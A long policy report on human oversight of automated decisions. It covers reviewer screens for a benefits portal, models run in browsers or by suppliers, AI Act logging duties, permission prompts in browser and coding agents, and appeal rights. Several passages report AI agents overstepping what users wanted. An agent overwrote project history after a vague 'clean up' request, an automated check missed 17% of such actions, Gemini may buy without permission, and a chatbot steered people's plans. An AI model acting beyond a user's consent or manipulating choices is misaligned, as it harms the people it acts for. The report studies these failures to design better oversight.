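Many offices ask for a written reason only when someone departs from the recommendation, as the Polish job centres did. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) raises the same concern about Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers. According to the public register of algorithms, the caseworker has the final say. A civil society worker pointed out that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to justify any disagreement in a report to quality assurance staff, and that the register can't show these conditions.

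Asking for the same record either way removes that pressure, but writing doesn't necessarily make people think harder. *AI Watchdog* tested this on 150 people who planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them. Without a warning, they followed its steering 71.7% of the time. A plain warning at the right moment reduced this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written reply, the study detected no benefit over having no warning. With 30 people in each group, it could have missed a small effect, and the result may not apply to caseworkers because the participants were members of the public. Still, it is a reason to keep the writing short.

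The questions on the page also matter. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) proposes that people record a first assessment and at least one plausible alternative, then ask what observation would show that the AI is wrong. This proposal is theoretical rather than a trial result. Applying it to the portal would mean replacing an empty "reason" box, where reviewers could paste "savings too high", with a specific question such as "What would make this applicant eligible, and have you ruled it out?"

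### What friction costs

A 30-second wait before each of the portal's 300 recommended refusals would take two and a half hours of the reviewers' 60-hour week. An extra minute to record a first view would take five hours, enough to review 25 more applicants. In the hard winter, when reviewers have only six minutes for each case, that minute would leave less time for reading documents. But recording a first view doesn't always add time. The radiologists who did it spent no longer on the task than the others, about 190 seconds per X-ray on average, perhaps because they were writing down a judgment they would otherwise have made in their heads.

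Friction also annoys people. In the meal experiment, people tended to handle the AI's errors better when they liked and trusted the system less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and worsen performance. An agency that asks reviewers which screen they prefer may therefore choose the one that protects applicants least, but if it ignores their preferences altogether, reviewers will look for ways around the friction.

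Forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues grouped participants by how much they enjoy demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it most. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at the easier step of finding the right ingredient. So two applicants with the same misread statement might get different protection depending on who opens their file.

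Finally, any obstacle can become routine. *Who Does What?* mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. A reviewer who has answered the same question 30 times a day for a year may type her answer before she reads the file. Some participants in the grading workshops felt bored or useless after 20 minutes of oversight. The portal should have very few obstacles, and each should require something that changes from case to case.

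### A screen for the portal's refusals

A reviewer opens the next case, which is at the top of her queue because the applicant's rent is due on Friday. The screen shows the form on the left, the bank statement on the right, and no score. She has to decide whether the applicant qualifies, and neither answer is preselected. She selects "yes" and clicks the line of the bank statement on which she based her decision.

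The page shows what the software found only after the reviewer has given her own answer. The software counted a payment on 4 March as monthly wages. The page marks that payment, and the reviewer sees that it was a one-off payment from an insurer. Because her answer differs from the model's result, the page asks which document settles the matter. If she had answered "no", it would have asked what could make the applicant eligible and whether she had ruled that out. Either answer takes one line, so agreeing with the model is no quicker than disagreeing. She then chooses whether to approve the application, refuse it or ask for more information.

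| Element | The portal's choice | Main basis | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | Urgent cases first, then the longest wait | Reasoning about fairness and bunched cases | Weak |
| Colours and scores | None | Fogliato and colleagues | Moderate: experts, but only 19 of them |
| Outcome | Nothing preselected, three equal buttons | Reasoning about clicks and logs | Weak |
| Bulk actions | Only for holding cases back | The need to consider each person | Strong, though not from experiments |
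| Case file | Documents open, software's readings outlined afterwards | The Allegheny study, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* | Moderate |
| Timing | Recommendation after a first view | Buçinca and colleagues and Yan in favour, Schlicker and colleagues against | Mixed |
| Wording | A fact, not "refuse" | *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence* | Moderate: one large experiment |
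| Reasons | Each linked to a line in a document | *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance*, the law school test experiment | Moderate |
| Written record | One line, whatever she decides | *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*; *AI Watchdog* found no gain from writing | Weak |

Hiding the model's recommendation at first also achieves little on this portal if only recommended refusals reach the reviewer, because she knows the recommendation before she opens the file. The agency could mix in the 50 approvals it samples each week, but six out of seven cases in the queue would still be recommended refusals. The page can hide the model's reasons until she has looked at the file herself, which may keep the software's mistake from influencing how she reads the statement. But the experiments that support forming a first view hid the answer itself, so the agency should expect a smaller benefit than in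 those experiments. If reviewers run short of time, the agency should drop this step before it puts the documents back behind a link.

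## Models that run in the user's browser or come from a supplier

Models that determine access to welfare, insurance or healthcare could rely on client-side inference, which means they run on the user's device instead of on a server. W3C lists this risk under human oversight without a remedy. If the model runs in an applicant's browser, the applicant's documents may never reach the agency, so a reviewer there would be unable to open them.

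A model on a supplier's server causes the reverse problem, because the agency has the documents but can't see or control the model.

### How a model runs in a browser

A web page can load its own model or use one that the browser provides. In either case, the model needs fast access to the device's processors.

WebGL, the oldest of the usual routes, is an interface for drawing graphics, so developers have to express a model's arithmetic as drawing operations. WebGPU gives pages more direct access to the graphics processor, for calculation as well as drawing. W3C's *GPU for the Web Working Group* lists it as a Candidate Recommendation Draft, a stage before a finished standard. Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari support it on at least some systems, according to web.dev's *WebGPU is now supported in major browsers*.

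The Web Neural Network API (WebNN) is specific to machine learning. The web page describes the model's operations, and the browser passes them to suitable software and chips on the device. W3C published an updated Candidate Recommendation for WebNN in January 2026 (Kostiainen, 2026). According to Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2025), the plan for a public trial, WebNN could use the ordinary processor on every platform, but support for graphics processors and specialised AI chips was more limited. Microsoft's *WebNN [Closed]* gives 11 August 2026 as the end date of the trial in Edge. The minutes of W3C's *WebML WG Teleconference* (2026), held two days later, show that the working group was still designing important features, such as support for inputs of varying size.

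Some browsers also have a built-in model. The Prompt API, which Chrome for Developers (2026) announced for Chrome 148 in May, lets a page send instructions to Gemini Nano, a small Google language model that runs on the device. MDN's *Prompt API* reference page warns that the interface doesn't work in some of the most widely used browsers and that two browser vendors oppose it. A W3C community group, which works on ideas before formal standards work begins, is still developing it. According to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the group agreed in June 2026 that browsers should have to use a permissively licensed model, though not necessarily the same one.

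Who chooses the model matters most for oversight. An agency can record which version of the model each applicant ran if its own page supplies the model, but usually can't if the page uses the browser's model.

### What the reviewer can no longer see

Suppose the agency that runs the example portal starts using software in the browser to read bank statements. The software finds the applicant's income and savings, sends those two figures to the server and leaves the statement on her phone. If it adds a zero to her savings, the reviewer sees a large sum and nothing that contradicts it. Even a reviewer with enough time and authority could then confirm the refusal.

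The reading may also depend on the applicant's device. According to Chrome for Developers' *Model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser tests the graphics processor and then downloads a larger or smaller version of Gemini Nano, or none if the hardware is too weak. It later replaces the model in the background, and it may delete the model when the disk is nearly full, even while the model is in use. A reviewer quoted in W3C TAG's *Prompt API* (2025), a record of discussions among W3C's technical architects, said that developers should not expect the same output across browsers, devices or even sessions.

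Suppose the smaller model misreads one statement in 20 and the larger one misreads one in 100. If 400 of the portal's 1,000 weekly applicants have the smaller model, it misreads 20 of their statements, and the larger one misreads six of the other 600. An agency that tests the portal only on new office laptops would expect ten errors a week and get 26. Most would affect people with older devices, who probably also have the least money.

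The agency would struggle to find this pattern because web pages can't read the version of Chrome's model. Ellis (2025) asked about this in *Chrome Built-in-AI version control*, and a Google engineer replied that Chrome deliberately hides the version from scripts and that nobody can stay on an older one. An applicant could look up the version on one of the browser's internal pages, but few would know how. Web Models API's *Models belong in every browser* proposes an interface that would solve this part of the problem. A page would name an exact release, and the browser would either run that release or report that it couldn't. The proposal leaves open what happens when someone withdraws an old model.

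If the agency supplied its own model and ran it through WebGPU or WebNN, it would know which version was running. But different chips can round numbers slightly differently, which could change the result for an applicant whose score is very close to the cut-off.

The applicant also controls the browser. With a little technical knowledge, she can change the savings figure before the browser sends it, and the server can't reliably detect the change. The agency should therefore trust a figure from the browser no more than one she typed herself.

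### People who fail before they apply

If a check in the browser has to succeed before the form can be sent, the agency may have no record of a failure. Suppose the software can't read the statements of 4% of the people who start an application. For the 1,000 applications that arrive each week, about 1,042 people would have started one, and 42 would have been unable to submit it. If those 42 qualify as often as other applicants do, about 30 of them should have received a grant. That is half the number of wrong refusals, but no reviewer can help these people because their applications never reach a queue.

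The server can count them without collecting their documents by recording only that someone started an application, whether the check succeeded, and whether they submitted the application. If far more people started applications than submitted them, the agency would have reason to investigate.

### Face, age and exam checks

Discord, a chat service, said in February 2026 that its facial age check analyses a video on the user's device and that the video never leaves it. This protects the user's privacy, but if the software mistakes an adult for a child, no employee can watch the video and correct the result. The user has to supply other evidence, such as an identity document, which could be stolen. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that attackers had obtained images of identity documents through a customer service contractor, including some that users had sent to appeal against age decisions.

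Amazon's Face Liveness service uses a server to check that a real person is in front of the camera. A small model in the browser only helps the user position her face. The browser then sends a video to Amazon, which returns a confidence score and can supply still images. A company that keeps those images can show them to a reviewer if a user complains.

Proctorio, a service for supervising online exams, has used a browser extension to detect the student's face on her own computer, while also recording the exam for staff to review. Robin Pocornie, a student in Amsterdam, complained in 2022 that the software had trouble detecting her face because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights first found grounds to presume discrimination, but in 2023 it accepted the university's evidence that there had been none. Reviewing a recording later doesn't help a student who can't get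 into her exam, so a check that controls entry needs someone who can let her in immediately, whatever caused the problem.

### Keeping both privacy and evidence

How much evidence a service should collect depends on the decision. A website that only needs to know whether someone is an adult can often use a yes or no from the device, as long as people who fail the check have another way to prove their age. But a reviewer who may refuse someone money for rent needs to see the person's bank statement.

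The portal can still use the browser's result as a hint. The software fills in the income and savings, and the applicant checks both figures before she sends them. She is the person most likely to notice an extra zero, which a format check would miss. Web Models API also recommends letting people review the values in its receipt reader example, even though the output always fits the required format.

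The agency can then ask for evidence only when it needs it. If the model recommends approval, the statement stays on the applicant's phone unless her case is in the weekly sample of 50 approvals. If the model recommends refusal, the portal shows her the figures and the reason a reviewer needs the statement, and she can choose whether to send it. The agency would collect at most 350 statements a week instead of 1,000. However, someone who falsely reports low savings and gets a recommended approval would have only a 1 in 14 chance of being asked for proof. An agency that pays out cash may reasonably consider that too low and ask everyone for a statement.

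The applicant can freely choose whether to send the evidence only if withholding it doesn't lead to automatic refusal. She might prefer to show a letter from her bank or explain her finances to a caseworker by phone. The portal should also tell her who will see the statement and when the agency will delete it.

Some people need a route that doesn't involve a model. W3C's note calls for a "meaningful option not to use ML systems" and for fallbacks where a system doesn't work equally well for everyone. On the portal, this could be a plain form and an upload that goes straight to a member of staff. If all 42 people who fail the browser check used it, reviewing their cases at 12 minutes each would take about eight and a half hours a week. The link should be on the first page, and these applicants should not wait longer than the others, because a longer wait would force people in a hurry to use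 the model.

W3C warns that local processing can be an excuse to shift the cost of computation to users, who may then need more powerful devices. But it also points out that if people distrust local models and turn them off, a site may send their data to a less secure server instead.

### When the model belongs to a supplier

Many agencies use a model that a supplier runs. The agency's server sends the applicant's details to the supplier and gets back a score or some text. The reviewer can see the input, but the supplier controls the model and can change it.

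Suppose the supplier installs a new version of the model under the old name. It still recommends 300 refusals a week, but now 80 are wrong instead of 60. A manager who watches only the total wouldn't notice the change. The reviewers might find more mistakes, but they couldn't tell whether the model or the applicants had changed.

The contract should require the supplier to send a version number with every answer, announce updates and keep the old version available while the agency tests the new one. The agency can also check for changes itself by sending the same 100 settled cases, with names removed, to the model every morning. If the recommendations suddenly change and the supplier hasn't announced an update, the agency should stop relying on the model until it knows why. A language model's wording may vary from day to day, so the agency should compare the outcomes it recommends.

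Missing reasons are harder to deal with. If the supplier returns only "0.38, refuse", the agency can't tell the reviewer which payment lowered the score. SCHUFA's business partners had a similar problem, because the company kept the factors and their weights secret. A separate language model can write a plausible explanation from the application, but it can't explain the score because it has no access to the calculation that produced it. An agency that needs to explain its refusals should buy a model that returns reasons with each score, or have the reviewer decide from the documents and explain her own decision.

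Suppliers can also fail completely. W3C lists dependence on an outside model as a risk to a "possibly critical component" of a web application. If the portal gets no answer from the supplier, it should put the application in the reviewers' queue and never treat the missing score as a low one.

W3C seems unsure how responsibility should be divided. It holds that developers should take responsibility for other companies' models in their systems, but its list of risks suggests that using such a model may pass responsibility, "in part?", to the company that made it. The supplier has legal duties of its own, but a contract can't remove the agency's duties. The contract can make the supplier pay compensation or help with an investigation, but the agency still has to answer to an applicant it wrongly refused, and it can't refer her to a company she has never dealt with.

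### A record of the decision

A later reviewer, such as a caseworker handling an appeal, should be able to reconstruct the case without relying on anyone's memory. The table shows a record for the applicant whose insurance payment the software mistook for wages.

| What to record | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The form, the bank statement and the figures the software took from it | Comparing the document with the software's reading |
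| Model version | Version 3.2, run on the supplier's server, cut-off 0.40 | Finding other cases with the same fault |
| Output | Score 0.38, refusal recommended, payment of 4 March counted as wages | Seeing what the model got wrong |
| What the reviewer saw | Form and statement first, the software's finding after her first view | Judging what could have influenced her |
| Decision | Approved, against the recommendation | Knowing who decided and whether she departed from the model |
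| Reasons | "One-off payment from an insurer, see statement, line 14" | Checking her reasoning against the document |
| Time | Opened 10:02, first view 10:09, decided 10:12 | Seeing whether she had time to read the file |

The record has to contain the output itself because running the model again may not reproduce it. The supplier may have withdrawn that version, and a language model can give different answers to the same question. The agency also needs to know what was on the screen, since the reviewer may not have been able to open every document in the file. Saving the page version and the order in which items appeared is usually enough.

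If a model in the applicant's browser produced a figure, the record should include that fact and the model's version, or "unknown" if the browser hides the version. A later reviewer would have to guess what an empty field meant.

This record contains a lot of private information. The agency can limit the harm from a leak by restricting access and deleting the bank statement once the time for appeals and audits has passed. It can remove the applicant's identity and keep the version, outcome and reason for longer to look for patterns.

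### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties take effect in December 2027, along with its other high-risk duties. Under Article 12, the supplier must build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Article 19 requires the supplier to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

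These duties don't guarantee a record like the one in the table. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For a benefits model, the Act doesn't explicitly require the log to show what the reviewer saw or why she decided as she did, so a log could satisfy Article 12 and still be of little use to someone handling an appeal.

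The words "under their control" may also exclude logs from models that run in the browser. If the only log is on the applicant's phone, neither the supplier nor the agency clearly controls it. The portal can avoid this by sending the result and the available version information to the server as part of the application.

Six months may also be too short. The patient who challenged Cigna's refusal to pay for a blood test won seven months after the test. If an agency deletes its logs after six months, it could destroy evidence while an appeal is still open. The portal should keep each record until the deadline for challenging the decision has passed, and suspend deletion as soon as someone appeals.

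## When users hand their own decisions to software

A browser agent is software that uses a language model to open web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for its user. Unlike an agency's reviewer, who decides about other people, a traveller who asks a browser agent to book her flight is both the reviewer and the affected person, because she checks the agent's work and bears the consequences of its mistakes. Under the W3C principle, she should hand over control only if she does so explicitly, with full information and for a specific context.

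W3C lists frequent permission requests as a risk, even though they are the obvious way to follow this principle. If browsers asked users to allow every new feature that someone could abuse, users might make fewer informed decisions because they wouldn't have the time or energy to understand each request. W3C calls this permission or decision fatigue and lists no remedy. It still wants browsers to ask before a site uses a camera or microphone, so its concern is the number of requests.

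### How people answer an agent's prompts

The best recent figures come from coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer and can ask for permission before each command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan describes a whole piece of work, which users can compare with what they wanted, while a permission prompt usually covers one technical command.

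Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which another model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped only six that the check let through, so using both would have blocked 943.

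Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default. The testers weren't risking their own projects, so they were probably less careful than someone spending her own money. Some of the decline may reflect who reaches 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner.

Many users also change their settings so that the software asks for permission less often. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff using the company's coding agent, Codex, allowed every command that starts with "python". Such a rule lets the agent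 run almost any program.

People supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let a coding agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each action to monitoring the work, although it notes that they may also have been doing harder tasks.

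Monitoring works well for code, which a developer can test and change before releasing it. It is less useful when software books a flight, because the payment takes a second and the traveller may not be watching.

### What browser agents leave to the user

Developers have responded by asking users about fewer steps, but they treat the important ones differently. The table compares three agents described in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and *Use Claude in Chrome safely*.

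| | ChatGPT's cloud browser | Gemini in Chrome | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Asks for confirmation in the chat | May ask the user to take over and finish the payment | Not allowed |
| Passwords | The user types them into a form that the model can't see | Google's password manager signs in, if the user permits it | A separate password manager can fill them in without showing them to the model |
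| Other steps | Asks before opening a new website, unless the user changes the setting | Aims to ask before sending messages, submitting forms or changing data | In the newer side panel, an automated check reviews each action by default |

A confirmation prompt lets a user stop a payment, while taking over the browser can also keep her password or card number from the model. That protection depends on the takeover working when she needs it. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer sometimes could not take over because the page had frozen.

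A confirmation also depends on the software recognising that a step needs one. Google warns that Gemini may complete a purchase without the user's permission. If the agent mistakes a "reserve" button that charges the traveller's card for a free hold, she may never see a prompt. A ban on purchases doesn't depend on her attention, but the software still has to recognise a purchase to enforce the ban.

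### Limits by site, sum and time

A user can also restrict an agent before it starts. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, she can allow or block individual websites. An optional Lockdown Mode limits or turns off some features that connect ChatGPT to the web or outside services, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026).

Spending limits are newer. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for sign-in standards, points out that today's payment systems assume a person is present at checkout and offer limited support for delegating authority to software. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to address this. Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026) describes an agent that buys only within the brands, products and maximum sum the user specifies.

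The three main types of signed record in AP2 include an "intent mandate", which sets out the conditions under which the agent may buy while the user is away, and a "cart mandate", which records her approval of the exact items. If the traveller authorises any flight to Lisbon on 14 May for under €200, the agent could buy a €190 ticket with a nine-hour stopover. Her limit caps the loss, but nobody checks the agent's choice before it buys. Google's agentic checkout combines advance conditions with final approval. It waits until an item reaches the user's target price and then asks her to authorise the purchase, payment method and delivery address.

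Signed records can also serve as evidence in a dispute, according to a newer version of the AP2 specification. Such evidence would help the traveller if the agent spent €300, but it would hurt her if she had forgotten to rule out stopovers, because the airline could show that she had agreed to the purchase.

Time limits on permissions vary more. In OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. But ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps a user signed in to a website for later tasks until the sign-in expires or she deletes it. If she signs in to an airline's site to book one flight, the agent may still have access to her account when she asks for something unrelated. It should still ask before a consequential action, but it could read her other bookings. W3C lists this kind of risk as "function creep", in which a use that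 someone agreed to in one context spreads to others without her explicit consent. Signing the agent out after each task would fit the W3C principle better, though the user would have to sign in again next time.

### Forty prompts or two

Suppose booking the flight takes 40 steps. In 38 of them, the agent searches, compares flights and fills in forms. In the other two, it pays for a non-refundable ticket and emails the arrival time to the traveller's client. If the agent asks the traveller before every step and she takes ten seconds to answer each prompt, she has to stay at her screen and spend nearly seven minutes answering. If it asks only before the payment and the email, she can spend 30 seconds on each, or one minute in total.

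If the agent asks her 40 times, she has a chance to catch a mistake at any step. She could stop it from typing her passport number into a website she doesn't trust, a disclosure she couldn't undo by cancelling the booking. But she would learn very little from most of the prompts. "Click Continue?" doesn't show that the agent chose the wrong month three steps earlier.

An agent that asks the traveller for approval only twice does not ask before entering their passport number. The traveller can also miss the earlier choices that led to the ticket. If the agent filtered out morning flights early on, the traveller might approve an evening flight without learning that a cheaper one left at 9 a.m. Decisions that institutions make in several stages have the same weakness.

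However, many early mistakes are still visible at the end. A traveller can catch a wrong date chosen in step 3 as late as step 39 if the confirmation states the date, airports, passenger, price and refund terms.

A rough calculation shows when two prompts are better than 40. Suppose she catches 13.6% of harmful mistakes when she answers 40 prompts, as the testers did. Suppose also that when the agent asks only at the two important steps, she catches half of the harmful mistakes visible there. The one-half is a guess, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI measured it. Asking twice then catches more mistakes if over 27% of all harmful mistakes are visible at those two steps (0.136 divided by 0.5).

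Irreversible steps like these seem to be rare. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, 0.8% of almost a million actions by agents its customers had built appeared irreversible, though Anthropic's own model made that judgment. If such steps were spread at random, just over a quarter of 40-step tasks would include at least one.

Some coding agents ask the user even less often. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from inside OpenAI in which Codex took 10,000 actions, 720 of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval. An automated reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user about the other three. At these rates, a user would see about three prompts per 40-step task with manual approval, but only one prompt in more than 80 such tasks with the automated reviewer. An agent that books travel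 would need to ask more often, because fewer of its steps could stay inside a restricted area on the user's computer, as many coding steps do.

### Who decides whether a step is reversible

Developers make the first choice by listing the steps that need approval. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* says the company designed its personal agent to ask before high-stakes actions such as spending money or sending emails. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes a much broader rule, under which the agent asks before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. Under Mistral's rule, the traveller would have to approve even a calendar entry that she could easily delete.

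A model then has to apply the list to a particular case. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of an earlier version of the company's automated check on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The check let about nine of them (17%) through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but treated something vague as consent. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The software therefore has to determine whether the user agreed to a step, as well as whether the step is irreversible.

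The user can adjust some of these choices. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that range from asking every time to allowing everything for some apps, with settings in between that allow reading or low-risk actions. The user may also know things that no general list covers. Buying a refundable €900 ticket is hard to reverse for someone whose rent is due tomorrow, because the refund may take a week. She should be able to tell the agent to ask before any payment above a sum she chooses, refundable or not.

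Whether an action can be undone often depends on other people. The airline decides whether to refund a ticket, and no one can take back an email once a client has read it. An agent can avoid some of these problems by choosing steps that the user can reverse herself, such as saving the email as a draft or reserving a fare with free cancellation. It could also wait ten minutes before sending the email, so that she has time to cancel it.

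Coding agents already rely on the ability to undo changes. Anthropic lets its agent edit files inside a project without the automated check, because developers can review the edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions. But version control can't restore work that nobody has saved to it, so the check now looks for such work before the agent runs a command that could discard it. Undo also requires someone to notice the mistake in time. For example, a traveller who finds out at the airport that her booking has the wrong date can no longer cancel for free.

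### Whose judgment should prompts protect?

The argument for asking a traveller's consent often starts from her authority over her own money and accounts. A company that chooses which steps to ask her about has already made part of the decision for her. Anthropic and OpenAI, which published most of these figures, also sell agents and benefit when people let those agents run longer. Some people do read every prompt, and Anthropic concedes that its automated check is arguably a step backwards for them. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, the college's advice on a related Anthropic product, recommends manual approval for anything hard to undo, such as sending a message or making a purchase.

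Anthropic, by contrast, argues that requiring approval for every action adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that people mainly need to be able to monitor the agent and step in. The settings data support the first claim better than the approval rate does. Someone who gets tired of 40 prompts, of which only two matter, may turn them all off.

An automated check can't replace those two prompts, because it is designed to detect dangers such as leaked data or destructive commands, not to confirm what the traveller wants. It would probably allow a ticket for the wrong weekend.

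Google and Anthropic hold users responsible for what the agent does. Google includes unexpected purchases, and Anthropic also includes purchases, although it bars Claude in Chrome from making them. Holding users responsible is hard to defend when they were never asked to approve the action. If a developer decides that a step doesn't need the user's approval, the developer should accept at least some of the responsibility when that step harms the user.

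Rare, well-chosen prompts fit the W3C principle better than constant ones. If the traveller gets 40 prompts and stops reading them, her consent is explicit but hardly informed. The agent should ask before it pays, sends a message or shares sensitive information, and people who want to approve every step should still be able to. For an expensive ticket, the agent could also use a form of cognitive forcing by having her type the travel date from memory before it shows the date it chose.

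## Giving the affected person a human answer

A traveller can stop her browser agent before it pays for a ticket, but someone the example portal has refused can only appeal, which means asking the agency to look again. The appeal starts when the agency notifies her that a model was involved and gives reasons she can act on. She can then add facts, and a reviewer who did not make the first decision sends her a reasoned answer by a fixed date. If she wins, the agency corrects its records and looks for other people with the same problem.

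### What each law gives her

No single law requires all of these steps.

| Law | Who can use it | What it gives them | Time limit for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22(3) | People subject to a solely automated decision that rests on a contract or consent | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, a way to contest the decision | One month, or three in complex cases |
| UK Article 22C | People subject to any solely automated significant decision | The same, plus information about the decision | One month, or three in complex cases |
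| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Users whose posts or accounts an online platform restricts, and people who report content | A free complaint and a reasoned decision | "Timely" |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | People who work through an app | An explanation, a contact person and a review | Two weeks |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision based on the output of a high-risk system | An explanation | None stated |

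If a national law authorises the agency to refuse people automatically, Article 22(3) doesn't apply, and that law must provide the safeguards. Article 22C of the UK GDPR, *Safeguards for automated decision-making*, makes no such distinction.

Neither article helps an applicant whose case a reviewer has properly considered, because her refusal is not solely automated. Article 86 of the AI Act helps her in part, since it also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. But it entitles her only to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, not to a new decision. An agency that offers everyone the same appeal doesn't have to argue with each applicant about how much its reviewer contributed to the decision.

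### A notice with usable reasons

People can't challenge a decision they don't know about. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) describes Jason, who was looking for social housing. He learned only after requesting his data that software had miscalculated his income and excluded him from viewings. People also need to know more than the outcome. The Dutch regulator fined Uber partly for not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions, PPC Land (2026) reported.

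The main judgment on giving reasons is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian operator refused CK a phone contract for €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

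The CJEU held that she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, including why the disclosed score differed from the assessment behind the refusal. A company therefore can't satisfy the law with a simplified account that doesn't match what its software did. The explanation must be concise and let the person understand which of her data the software used. Neither a formula nor a description of every step of the calculation meets this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

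The Court based this standard on the explanation's purpose, which is to let people give their view and contest the decision. If a company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

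In April 2026, the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published draft practical advice on applying these principles. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes a layered approach in which people first see a short overview of the decision, its consequences, their rights and the data that mattered most, and can then click through to a personal explanation. The regulator also warns against words such as "may" and "could", which an Amsterdam court found too unclear.

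PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) gives the consultation draft's example of a bad reason: "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1." The better version says that the organisation rejected the loan application and that the amount requested had the greatest influence. The applicant still doesn't know how much she could have borrowed. A comparative explanation, which shows what data would have changed the outcome, is more useful to her.

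Comparisons can also reveal a factor that should never have counted. The draft describes a Finnish man who learned, after software rejected his loan application, that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. Changing his application wouldn't have helped, but this gave him a strong reason to challenge the decision.

The draft cites a study that found none of these techniques explains a decision fully enough for the affected person to check it. The draft also says that a language model's account of its own decision doesn't count as an explanation, because the model can't evaluate its own parameters or training. Before using an opaque model for automated decisions, an organisation must find out whether it can explain them. The regulator planned to publish the final guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision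 Making*.

If the portal's software counted a one-off insurance payment as wages and nobody caught the mistake, a useful notice would read: "We counted the payment of 4 March as monthly wages, which put your income above the limit. Without it, you would have qualified." The applicant can then see the mistake and knows which document will prove it.

### Adding facts

Under the UK's Article 22C, organisations must let people make representations, which means giving their side. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the British regulator, the ICO, says this includes a chance to supply information the organisation may have missed. It also says the organisation should explain how to challenge a decision when announcing it, so the portal should put the link for challenges in the refusal notice.

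The appeal page can list the figures the agency relied on, with a button beside each to dispute it and upload a document. It also needs a blank text box and a phone number, because the applicant who is saving for a funeral has no wrong figure to dispute but needs to explain what the money is for.

### A different reviewer

The ICO distinguishes human involvement, which happens before a decision, from human intervention, which the affected person can request afterwards. The reviewer who handles that request needs the same authority and training as the first reviewer, and must have all the data the system used and consider anything the affected person has added. Spot checks don't count as intervention because the affected person doesn't request them.

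Neither Article 22(3) nor Article 22C requires the reviewer to be new to the case. This makes little difference if software made the first decision, but on the portal a reviewer would be judging her own refusal. Even a new reviewer may not be enough. At Cigna, only an outside reviewer overturned the refusal to pay for a blood test. The agency could give appeals to the third trained person it already needs to cover sick leave. She should read the applicant's evidence before her colleague's reasons for the refusal.

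### Must a person read every complaint?

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, which Hannes Snellman's *Art. 20 DSA* reproduces, requires online platforms to give users at least six months to complain about a removed post or a suspended account. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not "solely on the basis of automated means".

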